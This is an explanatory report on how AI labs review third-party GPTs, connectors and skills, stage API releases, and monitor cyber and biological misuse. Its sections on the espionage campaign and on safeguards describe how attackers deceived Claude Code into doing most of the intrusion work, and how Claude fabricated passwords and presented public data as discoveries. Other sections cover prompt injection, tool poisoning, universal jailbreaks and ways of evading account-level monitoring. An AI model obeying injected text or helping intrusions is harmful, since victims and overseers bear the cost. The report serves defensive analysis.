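Better review would probably have helped most with the 2,051 GPTs that Shen and colleagues found. OpenAI already had the names and descriptions, and a small research team found the violations with an inexpensive model and two human reviewers. Shen and colleagues recommend using a similar system to choose GPTs for human review, running regular test conversations, and keeping a record of creators who repeatedly break the rules.

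Test conversations would also be cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on model use to test 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. At that price, testing all 755,297 would cost about $9,700. Those tests would ask each GPT only five questions about one rule, so a full review would cost several times more, but still far less than paying a person to spend five minutes on each GPT.

The academic failures are harder to prevent. Removing a GPT that writes essays achieves little if the student can get the same essay from ChatGPT. OpenAI could train the base model to refuse, but a request for an essay to submit often looks the same as a request for an example to study. Similarly, one cybersecurity GPT refused to provide a monitoring tool when the user said the target had not consented, but agreed when the user left that out. A stricter model would have refused both times, but it would also have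 refused network administrators with permission to monitor their systems.

### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs and replace them with a new kind of plugin that combines instructions, files and connected apps. These plugins share little except the name with OpenAI's 2023 plugins. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, but they can still use existing ones and, with a suitable subscription, edit them. A forum post in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026) shows that this restriction was in place by 18 August.

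Business customers have had more time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record that most Enterprise customers could no longer create GPTs from 26 October 2026. OpenAI plans to retire their existing GPTs on 11 December. Customers with an approved delay and those using the version for US government security requirements have until 11 February 2027. The retirement will eventually affect every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI tells other customers to follow the notices for their own accounts.

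The store therefore still works in late November 2026, but few people can add to it. According to FormWise, a software vendor, OpenAI introduced "workspace agents" in April as the successor to GPTs for businesses, before it settled on plugins as the replacement. A thread on OpenAI's forum about who will have access after the move had 112 replies by 18 November.

OpenAI's migration tool turns a GPT's instructions into part of a plugin and keeps its connected apps. Pickaxe, which sells a competing product, says creators will have to rebuild their custom actions separately.

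## Directories of apps, connectors and skills

Outside developers now publish plugins for ChatGPT, which are also replacing custom GPTs. In December 2025, OpenAI invited developers to submit apps for a public directory (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*). It later combined that directory with the plugins for Codex, its coding agent, according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT-Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins, all based on MCP*. A plugin can contain a connection to an outside service, skills, or both. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model loads when a task requires them.

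Anthropic runs directories of connectors and plugins for Claude. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors on 19 June. Google opened its Connected Apps Platform on 28 October. *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) presents the platform as a single place for developers to build and track apps for Gemini and Google Search. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google already had more than 50 such apps, but is admitting only US developers to the preview at first.

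### How a listed app can cause harm

Most custom GPTs changed only how ChatGPT answered, but a connector can let the model read private data and act on it. A dishonest developer could list an app to collect that data. An honest developer's app can also cause harm if it passes malicious text written by someone else to the model.

That text can carry a prompt injection, which means instructions to the model hidden in the text. An injection can work because a model receives its real instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot always distinguish the two. A stranger could hide an injection in a calendar invitation, even if the company that runs the calendar has done nothing wrong. A dishonest developer can put one in a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool.

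All three labs therefore regulate descriptions. Google forbids apps to use deceptive or overly broad descriptions to get the model to choose them over competitors, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini*. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to call tools the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* contain similar bans. Reviewers can check an app's description before listing it, but they can't check content that arrives later, such as an invitation from a stranger.

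### The submission rules compared

In this table, "not reported" means that Search Engine Journal's account of Google's rules does not cover the point. Google may still have a rule on it.

| Criterion | OpenAI plugins | Anthropic connectors and plugins | Google Connected Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer verification | Identity or business check, plus proof of control over the server's domain | Verified contact details; GitHub access for plugins; no identity check documented and no proof of domain control | Not reported |
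| Testing before listing | Automated checks and possible manual review, with a test account and eight test cases | Automated scan; for connectors, staff test every tool only for the Verified label | Google reviews and tests every app |
| Read and write labels | Read-only, destructive and open-world labels on every tool | Read-only or destructive label on every connector tool; no mixing of reading and writing | Not reported |
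| Data minimisation | Only what the task needs; no full chat history, precise location, health records or passwords | Only what the tool needs; no access to chat history, Claude's memory or user files | Not reported |
| User confirmation | Labels inform ChatGPT's safeguards; the guidelines don't list which actions need approval | Destructive tools always ask; read-only tools can run without asking | Not reported |
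| Review after changes | Daily scan of tool definitions; new skills need a new review | No resubmission for connector tools, and no documented schedule for checking them; scan of every new plugin version | Not reported |
| Removal | At any time, for any reason, without notice; developers can appeal | For breaking the rules; effect on existing connections undocumented for connectors | Google can suspend or remove the app, or close the developer's account |

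OpenAI asks for more evidence of a developer's identity than Anthropic does. It rejects any plugin whose publisher has not completed the identity check, and its *Upload and submit your plugin* describes how developers prove they control a domain by placing a code there. Anthropic does not require proof of domain control, although the open MCP Registry, a public list of servers outside Anthropic's directory, does. Anthropic requires developers to affirm that they own or control the services they connect to, but a dishonest developer could affirm this falsely.

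The depth of testing also differs. When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic scans it automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. If the connector looks very useful, Anthropic's automated system may then select it for "Verified" review, in which staff run every tool. Selection depends more on usefulness than on danger, so a rarely used connector that reads medical records could stay at the "Community" level.

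Anthropic's *Connector verification* used to describe Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". Anthropic now says the testing covers quality and compatibility and "isn't a security audit". Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access to the user's data as a Verified connector's. Claude first reminds the user that nobody has reviewed the Community connector in depth, but Claude can also recommend any listed connector during a chat. OpenAI proactively suggests only plugins it selects, and people have to find the others by searching or following a link.

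Researchers found that the privacy policies of GPT actions often failed to mention the data the actions requested. OpenAI's review addresses this weakness. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists returning personal data that the privacy policy doesn't disclose as a common reason for rejection. Reviewers can compare a test response with the policy, but they have to trust the developer about what happens to data that stays on the developer's servers.

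### Why the read and write labels matter

Developers label their own tools. Claude can run a tool labeled read-only without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running one labeled destructive, so a wrong label could remove the user's chance to stop an action. Anthropic tries to make the labels easier to check by refusing any tool that can both read and write. Developers have to split such a tool into separate ones, so that permission to look at a calendar doesn't also cover changing it.

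OpenAI's labels carry slightly more information. Its destructive label covers deletions, overwriting and messages that can't be unsent, and developers must apply it even if a user could undo the action. The open-world label covers tools that reach the public internet or arbitrary recipients, including a web search that changes nothing. This is useful because read-only tools can also leak data. If the model puts a private detail into a search query, the company running the search receives it.

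OpenAI's automated review can challenge a label. The current guidelines no longer require developers to justify their labels in writing, though OpenAI's instructions for server review still refer to those justifications.

### A calendar app from submission to removal

Suppose a small company wants to list its calendar service for ChatGPT. Its app has three tools, which find free times, create events and cancel events. The company verifies its business and proves it controls its domain. OpenAI then connects to the company's server and records each tool's name, description, inputs and labels. Finding free times is read-only. Cancelling an event is destructive, and so is creating one if it emails the guests, because the company can't take the emails back.

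The company also supplies a test account filled with invented appointments, a video of the app and eight test cases. Five are requests that the app should handle, such as finding a free hour on Thursday. In the other three, the app should do nothing or give a safe answer, for example when someone asks it to pay for a hotel. OpenAI may use automated scans or manual review, and it doesn't promise that a person will examine every submission. After approval, the company that submitted the app decides when to publish it.

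The company has to apply again to reach Claude users, because OpenAI and Anthropic run separate processes, and an approval or listing in Claude doesn't transfer to OpenAI's directory. In the process Anthropic describes, the company confirms that it has run every tool itself and accepts seven policy statements. Anthropic's directory policy requires every developer to provide a test account, but according to its submission instructions, reviewers ask for access only if the connector goes to Verified review. So Anthropic could list the calendar as a Community connector before any of its staff had logged in.

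Six months later, the company adds a tool for sharing a calendar with outsiders, changes the free-time tool so that it accepts guests' email addresses, and deletes the cancellation tool. OpenAI removes the cancellation tool at its next daily scan. It holds back the sharing tool until that tool passes automated checks, and keeps the old definition of the free-time tool until the new one passes. If OpenAI holds a change by mistake, the company can appeal.

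With Anthropic, the company can make all three changes on its own server without resubmitting its connector. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* once said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools at the next connection. Anthropic has dropped that wording from its current instructions. Anthropic (2026) promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy but doesn't specify how often it checks a connector's tools. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown in the listing, so people could already be using a sharing tool while the company waits for approval to display its name.

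If the company also starts selling what it learns from people's appointments, the free-time tool could keep the same name, description and inputs, and still return the right answer. OpenAI's scan compares tool definitions, so it would not detect the change. OpenAI keeps a copy of each approved definition, but the tool itself runs on the company's computers. Anthropic has the same problem with its connectors.

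If a customer reports the sale, OpenAI can investigate the app and remove it. Anthropic can also remove a connector from its directory, but someone with the server's address can still add it as a custom connector, which Anthropic does not review. Neither lab can retrieve appointments the company has already sold.

### What researchers have found in open registries

Most of the measurements come from public code repositories and community marketplaces, where researchers can download the software and inspect it. Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers with automated code analysis and found general security flaws in 7.2%. A separate scanner designed for MCP flagged tool poisoning in 5.5% of the servers it checked. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions meant to manipulate the model. Poisoning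 is more likely to be deliberate than general security flaws, which are usually accidental, but a scanner can mistake a clumsy description for a malicious one.

A poisoned description does harm only if the model follows it. *MCPTox* (2025) tested 20 models with 1,312 malicious cases based on the tools of 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini 72.8% of the time, and even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Those models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed against current ones, but they explain why the labs started to police descriptions instead of relying on the model to ignore bad ones.

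The figures for skills are higher. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) combined code analysis with a language model to check 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills and severe patterns suggesting malicious intent in 5.2%. Skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have a vulnerability as those with only instructions. The method had a precision of 86.7%, so about 13% of its warnings were wrong.

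*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a stricter standard. It started with 98,380 skills from two community registries, checked how suspicious ones behaved, and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. This figure is far below 5.2% because a pattern that looks malicious can have an innocent explanation, and because researchers will miss some skills that hide what they do. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, but it would also vary by registry.

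skills.sh's *claude-connect* (2026) records that the skill failed a scan by the security company Snyk. Snyk rated it a critical risk because it told users to install scripts from an individual's account, and those scripts could read stored login credentials. Snyk warned of possible theft if the code was malicious or nobody had reviewed it. These findings gave good reason to inspect the skill but did not show that it had stolen anything.

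One actor was responsible for more than half of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, mostly by imitating known brands. An identity check like OpenAI's could make this harder, because the actor would need a new verified identity after each ban. After the researchers reported the malicious skills, the registries removed 93.6% of them within 30 days.

These percentages don't measure how many bad apps are in the labs' own directories. Developers who expect a review may never submit a malicious app, and the labs reject some of those they receive. But a listing in ChatGPT or Claude reaches more people and may make them less cautious. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to sample those directories and test the listed services, many of which they can't download.

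### A harmless tool that changed

The best-known case of a tool that became malicious after people had come to trust it is postmark-mcp, an open-source package that let AI systems send email through a service called Postmark. *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (Koi Security, 2025) reports that the package worked normally for 15 versions. In the next version, its developer added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi estimated that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

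Postmark did not develop the package, which came from an open registry. Both labs' rules would have given reviewers grounds to reject it. OpenAI refuses plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service, and Anthropic requires connectors to use the developer's own API or one the developer has permission to pass requests to. But if Postmark had run the server itself, it could have made the same change without altering the tool definitions.

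Koi could find the added line because users downloaded the code. A lab can likewise review skills and plugin files more thoroughly than remote services, because it can examine the files that users will receive. Anthropic scans each new version of a plugin and keeps offering the last published version if the new one fails. After a failed security scan, later versions also have to wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. OpenAI requires a new submission when a developer changes a plugin's skills, and it scans every skill before accepting the submission. If the files connect to a remote server, however, that server can still change after the review.

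### What review can establish and what protects users afterwards

For a remote service, reviewers can establish who submitted the app, how the developer described its tools and whether the tools worked in the tests. They can also catch a tool that returns too much data or is mislabeled. But they test with an account the developer created for them, so a dishonest developer could make the service behave well for that account alone. Later scans of the tool definitions won't reveal this, because they don't examine everything the service does with real customers' data.

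Once an app or connector is listed, users depend on other protections. Claude asks before it runs a destructive tool, which gives the user a chance to notice that a stranger's invitation has led it to try to cancel a meeting. These prompts are less useful if someone approves dozens a day without reading them, and Claude may not ask before it runs a read-only tool. Anthropic skips the usual warning when an app opens a link to a website its developer has declared in advance, but reviewers remove declared sites that the developer doesn't own.

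Permissions set a firmer limit. When a user connects an account, the service gives Claude a token, a digital key that carries only the permissions the user approved. If the user lets Claude read appointments in a legitimate calendar service but not change them, an injected instruction can't make Claude delete one, because the service will refuse the request. Anthropic says it encrypts the stored tokens and logs the details of each tool call.

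These protections work less well against a dishonest service. The user can approve a call to the free-time tool without learning that the company will sell the details, and the company can misuse data on its own computers without Claude's permission. The rules on data minimisation matter most here because the company can't sell data that Claude doesn't send it. Claude's logs would record what data left the conversation but not where it went afterwards.

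Anthropic tracks calls, errors and delays for each connector, which can reveal a broken server. But a server that secretly copied data while answering correctly would look normal in this data. User reports and outside investigations are more likely to expose it, though usually after the damage has begun.

Employers can add their own review. Dartmouth, a US university, treats every Claude connector as "a New Data Pipeline" and assesses it before anyone there can use it. After approval, others can install the connector without another review unless its scope changes. That rule would catch a calendar app that began requesting access to email, but not one whose developer started selling the appointment data it could already read.

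## Models that reached products before the API

OpenAI has launched several models in ChatGPT or its coding agent, Codex, before offering them through the API, so developers have sometimes had to wait to use a new model in their own software.

Delaying a model's API release can give OpenAI time to build safeguards, which matters because it controls less of what happens in the API than in its own products. A delay can also help sell ChatGPT subscriptions or save scarce computing power, so a gap between the product and API releases is weak evidence of caution. Most of the API dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog*.

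| Model | OpenAI's own product | API | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-using agent | 23 January 2025 | 11 March 2025, some developers only | 47 days |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 142 days |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days |
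| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day |

### Deep research and an explanation that OpenAI withdrew

Deep research is an agent that searches the web for many minutes and writes a long report with sources. OpenAI launched it for subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan and published a safety report on 25 February 2025, when it was widening access. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* quotes the safety report's original version, in which OpenAI said it was "only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API" while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion.

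OpenAI soon said that it had worded the report incorrectly and that its persuasion research had nothing to do with the API decision, according to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. The persuasion section of the revised *Deep Research System Card* (2025) doesn't mention the API. Deep research is therefore not a clear case of a model withheld because of persuasion risk, although the original sentence may have reflected what some people at OpenAI thought.

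The test results alone wouldn't have justified a delay. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion, and its framework at the time allowed it to deploy models rated Medium or lower. Human judges preferred deep research's arguments to a randomly chosen person's about 80–90% of the time, but OpenAI's other recent models did about as well. In a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, deep research won 24% of the time, while o3-mini, which developers could already use, won 62%. OpenAI ran this game without web browsing, so the result doesn't show how persuasive deep research would be if it could look up its target first.

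OpenAI also argued that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had low usage limits. The company thought real influence campaigns depended more on personal targeting, distribution and repeated exposure, which its tests didn't measure. An API would make all three easier to automate, so the worry in the original sentence was at least plausible.

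In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. By the time it released the API version in June, it had also made a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens for the main model and $2 for the smaller one, which weakens the argument that cost would deter propagandists. OpenAI described the models as the same ones available in ChatGPT. It appears not to have published a persuasion study explaining why the API was now acceptable.

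The API version also let developers connect the model to their own data through MCP servers, which made prompt injection more serious. In ChatGPT, OpenAI had stopped deep research from opening web addresses the model had made up, to prevent leaks of private data. After safety training, text-based attacks succeeded in at most 0.5% of tests and image-based attacks in at most 2.6%. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those it had tested.

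### Computer use, for some developers first

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used websites by clicking and typing in a browser on OpenAI's computers. On 11 March, OpenAI released the underlying model to developers as computer-use-preview. Only selected developers in the higher usage tiers got access, and those tiers depended largely on how much a developer had spent on the API. Past spending is weak evidence of a developer's intentions, but requiring it makes it more expensive to return with a new account after a ban.

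OpenAI said it was concerned that developers could now let the model control a whole operating system instead of a browser that OpenAI ran. It said it had run more safety tests and added checks for prompt injection, confirmation requests before sensitive actions, and tools to help developers isolate the model from the rest of a computer. It described this work in an updated system card, so in this case the public could read what had changed. OpenAI also admitted that the model completed only 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, and recommended that a person supervise it.

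Wider access came about a year later through a different model, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released to the API on 5 March 2026 with computer use built in. OpenAI scheduled the old preview for shutdown on 23 July. Developers have since gained more control over the safeguards. In the API, they can change when the model must ask before acting. When an agent works in a browser hosted by OpenAI, the developer's application handles sign-ins and decides which websites to allow.

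### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The model passed the preset score on all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. It scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on the web application test (90% against 87%), but OpenAI had judged the older model too inconsistent to count as High.

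On 5 February 2026, paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, but it was not yet available through the API. OpenAI said it was working on "enabling secure API access soon", according to heise's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* gives a more specific reason for the delay, which is that full API access would let people automate the model at scale. This explanation is Fortune's, but it fits OpenAI's view that the most serious attacks are long campaigns combining many steps, since an API makes it easy to run many steps at once.

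The 19-day wait was not unusually long, since developers had waited 27 days for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI did not consider High. Cybersecurity may have affected what OpenAI did during those 19 days, but there is little sign that it made the wait longer.

Users of the model in Codex had to log in, and the agent worked in a sandbox with no network access by default. For the API release, developers would have to build their own sandbox, and OpenAI planned to rely on safety identifiers for end users. On the day of the Codex launch, OpenAI also introduced a programme that gives vetted defenders more freedom, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI appears not to have published separate test results for the API safeguards when it opened access on 24 February.

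OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in its products first, launching it in ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April and in the API only a day later. At the first launch, it wrote in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that "API deployments require different safeguards". OpenAI could not have designed and tested a new set of safeguards overnight, so it must have done most of that work before the first launch.

This time OpenAI published an explanation, updating its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on the day of the API release to describe the API safeguards. Customers with a lot of security-related traffic, or whose products serve programmers, might agree to keep content that OpenAI's classifiers flagged as a severe risk, so that OpenAI could investigate it. Others would share information about threats. OpenAI kept its existing arrangements for most customers.

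The evidence that these safeguards worked was mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but it had set up the test version incorrectly, so the institute could not confirm that the final version was any better. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak verified in its other outside tests, but those jailbreaks were already known, and an attacker would look for new ones.

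### A flagged request, step by step

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on OpenAI's API, and a customer asks the assistant to find a flaw in a bank's server and write a program to exploit it. The company's software sends the request with the customer's safety identifier. Whether or not the model refuses, OpenAI's monitoring system checks the conversation in two stages.

A fast classifier first checks whether the text is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model identifies which part of OpenAI's list of threats it belongs to. Help with defending a network usually passes. OpenAI blocks clearly harmful content, such as working malware, for everyone. For GPT-5.5, it also began blocking some advanced work, such as large-scale searches for flaws, unless the user belonged to its trusted access programme.

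OpenAI published accuracy figures for this system when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. It set the first classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 88.8% of the model's dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. That proportion could be quite different in ordinary traffic. Still, a system that is wrong this often on hard cases shouldn't ban people by itself. OpenAI uses further automated analysis and, for some high-risk cases, human review before it acts against an account.

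Determined experts could also get past the second stage. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. In another exercise, they found 132 confirmed cases where the system failed to block something it should have. The UK institute took about ten hours to find a method that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

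Account-level enforcement matters because an attacker needs so many attempts. A classifier that misses one attempt in ten will still flag most of them, and OpenAI adds up the flags for each account over time. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the attempts across many accounts or, if the coding company is careless, many identifiers.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the rules in force in November 2026. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to the model, and further requests return an error. If the coding company has sent identifiers, OpenAI can suspend the one customer after human review and warnings. If it hasn't, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, and all its other customers lose the model too. This gives developers a strong reason to use identifiers even though they are optional.

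A company that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends. Since June 2026, developers have also had a safety dashboard that shows blocked requests by identifier. The coding company can use it to find the customer causing trouble and close that customer's account before OpenAI steps in.

OpenAI first used this two-stage design against biological misuse in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, and used a similar one for GPT-5. If someone asks GPT-5 through the coding assistant for help making a virus more dangerous, the first classifier looks for biology instead of cybersecurity, and the second checks whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI withholds answers from some suspect users until these checks finish.

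For biology, an organisation usually gets a seven-day warning period to stop the requests, while for cybersecurity it is suspended for seven days. In later tests of GPT-5.5, refusal training alone did not stop persistent experts from getting forbidden biological help from the model, but the second-stage classifier caught the most serious cases.

### What zero data retention takes away

Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want zero data retention instead of OpenAI's usual 30-day storage, because a stored conversation can leak or a court can demand it.

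OpenAI compensates by blocking more requests in real time. If a request from one of these customers looks suspicious, OpenAI may return an error, sometimes in the middle of an answer. It can still suspend a user or organisation that triggers too many warnings.

But once the text is gone, nobody at OpenAI can reread it. Suppose the coding company has zero data retention, and a bank reports a break-in three weeks after the company's customer made the request. OpenAI might have a record that one identifier triggered several warnings, but it couldn't see which server the customer had asked about or whether the model had helped. It also couldn't run an improved classifier over the old conversations or check whether the warnings had been false alarms. The coding company may have kept its own logs and may be willing to share them.

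This is a particular problem for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it can judge the most serious attacks better by looking at a whole campaign than at single actions. A request to scan a network and another to sort a list of passwords may each look routine, and an investigator needs stored text to reconstruct a campaign. OpenAI's agreements with some customers to preserve only flagged content are a sensible compromise, but they don't help with requests that no classifier flagged. Members of its trusted access programme for cybersecurity don't automatically get zero data retention.

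### Who watches customers of the cloud companies

Developers can also get OpenAI's models from other companies. Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex reached Microsoft's cloud. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI announced that developers could use GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through Amazon Bedrock. A bank may prefer to buy a model from the cloud company that already stores its data, but the lab may then not see the bank's requests.

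Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Azure is the clearest source on who was responsible. Microsoft ran the content filters and abuse monitoring, and could store requests for up to 30 days for its staff to review. OpenAI did not receive customers' requests or the answers to them. Microsoft could suspend customers who broke its rules, and it let approved customers turn off storage and human review.

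Amazon told Bedrock customers in 2025 that by default it did not store their requests and the models' answers or share them with the companies that made the models. It checked for abuse automatically. Customers could turn on logging, but they kept the logs themselves. Anthropic would have needed Amazon's help to investigate a suspected attack through Bedrock, and Amazon might have had to ask the suspect for the evidence.

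In its instructions for Claude from the same period, Google recommended that customers log 30 days of requests and answers, with the logs stored in the customer's own part of the cloud. The division of work now depends on whether the customer chooses the service run by Google or by Anthropic. Anthropic also makes 30-day retention a condition of access to its newest models.

These arrangements keep customers' data from one more company, but they can also make misuse harder to detect. An attacker could use OpenAI's API for one part of a campaign, Azure for another and Bedrock for a third. Each company would see only some of the requests and might not see enough to suspect anything.

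### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

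The hackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

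Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, telling affected organisations and working with the authorities. It later said it had improved its classifiers and its methods for detecting such attacks. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so we don't know how long the hackers worked before anyone noticed.

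The case supports the argument for keeping logs, because Anthropic had to connect many ordinary-looking tasks to see that they formed an attack. It gives less support for relying on real-time safeguards, because Claude's refusal training and Anthropic's classifiers did not stop the hackers from breaking into several organisations. Anthropic banned some accounts only during the ten-day investigation.

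Security researchers questioned how new and how autonomous the attack was. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the hackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its work. Anthropic also first reported that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

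Critics also complained that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other organisations can use to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Without these, outsiders could not confirm who was responsible or how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims and the investigation, but it also had a commercial interest in presenting Claude as capable and its own response as effective. The bans and the broad outline of the attack are plausible, but the 80–90% figure depends on Anthropic's reading of logs that nobody else has published.

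## OpenAI's cyber access programme for vetted users

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security workers. Their requests can look just like an attacker's, since someone who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix the software or attack a company that uses it.

If a lab applies the same refusal rules to every user, strict rules block defenders and loose ones help attackers. OpenAI had planned since at least December 2025 to treat known users differently, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that risk depends on who is using a model and how, as well as on what the model can do. It would keep the ordinary safeguards for most people and loosen them for users who had verified their identity.

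Relaxing the classifiers leaves the model's own refusals in place, so OpenAI also trains permissive variants that refuse less.

### How the programme grew during 2026

In the February pilot, the safeguards interrupted individuals less often if they had verified their identity. Security teams that wanted more permissive models could ask for an invitation. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

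On 14 April, OpenAI added more tiers and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest one. It fine-tuned the model to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps people who study malware. OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also demonstrated the model to about 50 US government security staff. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said government applicants went through the same vetting as companies.

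GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview. That month OpenAI also introduced Daybreak, now the name for its whole set of security products. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber* reports that OpenAI still recommended that most defenders use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards.

In June, OpenAI began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with those looser safeguards in the services they sell (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)). The vendors' clients benefit too, but OpenAI then depends on the vendors to know who those clients are and what they have agreed to. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* presents the vendors' knowledge of their clients' systems as an advantage.

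OpenAI reorganised the programme on 10 August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. The model, a variant of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, was the first in the series that the company rated Critical for cybersecurity.

### What each tier requires and unlocks

The rules below come from OpenAI's help site overview as of 30 November 2026 and its announcements of the two latest variants.

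| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Anyone with access to the model | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments | Approved business and enterprise organisations, with some individuals as exceptions | Red organisations with a separate approval |
| Main uses | Code review, patching, threat modelling | Judging reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attack tests, exploit development, vulnerability research | As for Red, with a more capable model |
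| What changes | Nothing | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on more general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |
| Added account security | None | Hardware security key for individual accounts | Administrator chooses the users and projects | As for Red, plus a list of approved internet addresses for API requests |

Applicants have to provide identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI may also ask about an organisation's security work and which OpenAI account it plans to use. In a company, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI doesn't specify in its overview which identity documents or proof of employment it accepts.

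Some of the criteria leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Besides identity, risk and intended use, it considers the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". In April, OpenAI had promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Someone who looks after one hospital's network may find it harder than a large security vendor to show that their work helps many others.

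After a company is approved, an administrator must switch Daybreak on for particular people or API projects, and the user or the software must then select it for the request. Otherwise, the ordinary safeguards still apply. This keeps the company from giving its whole workforce a more permissive model by accident.

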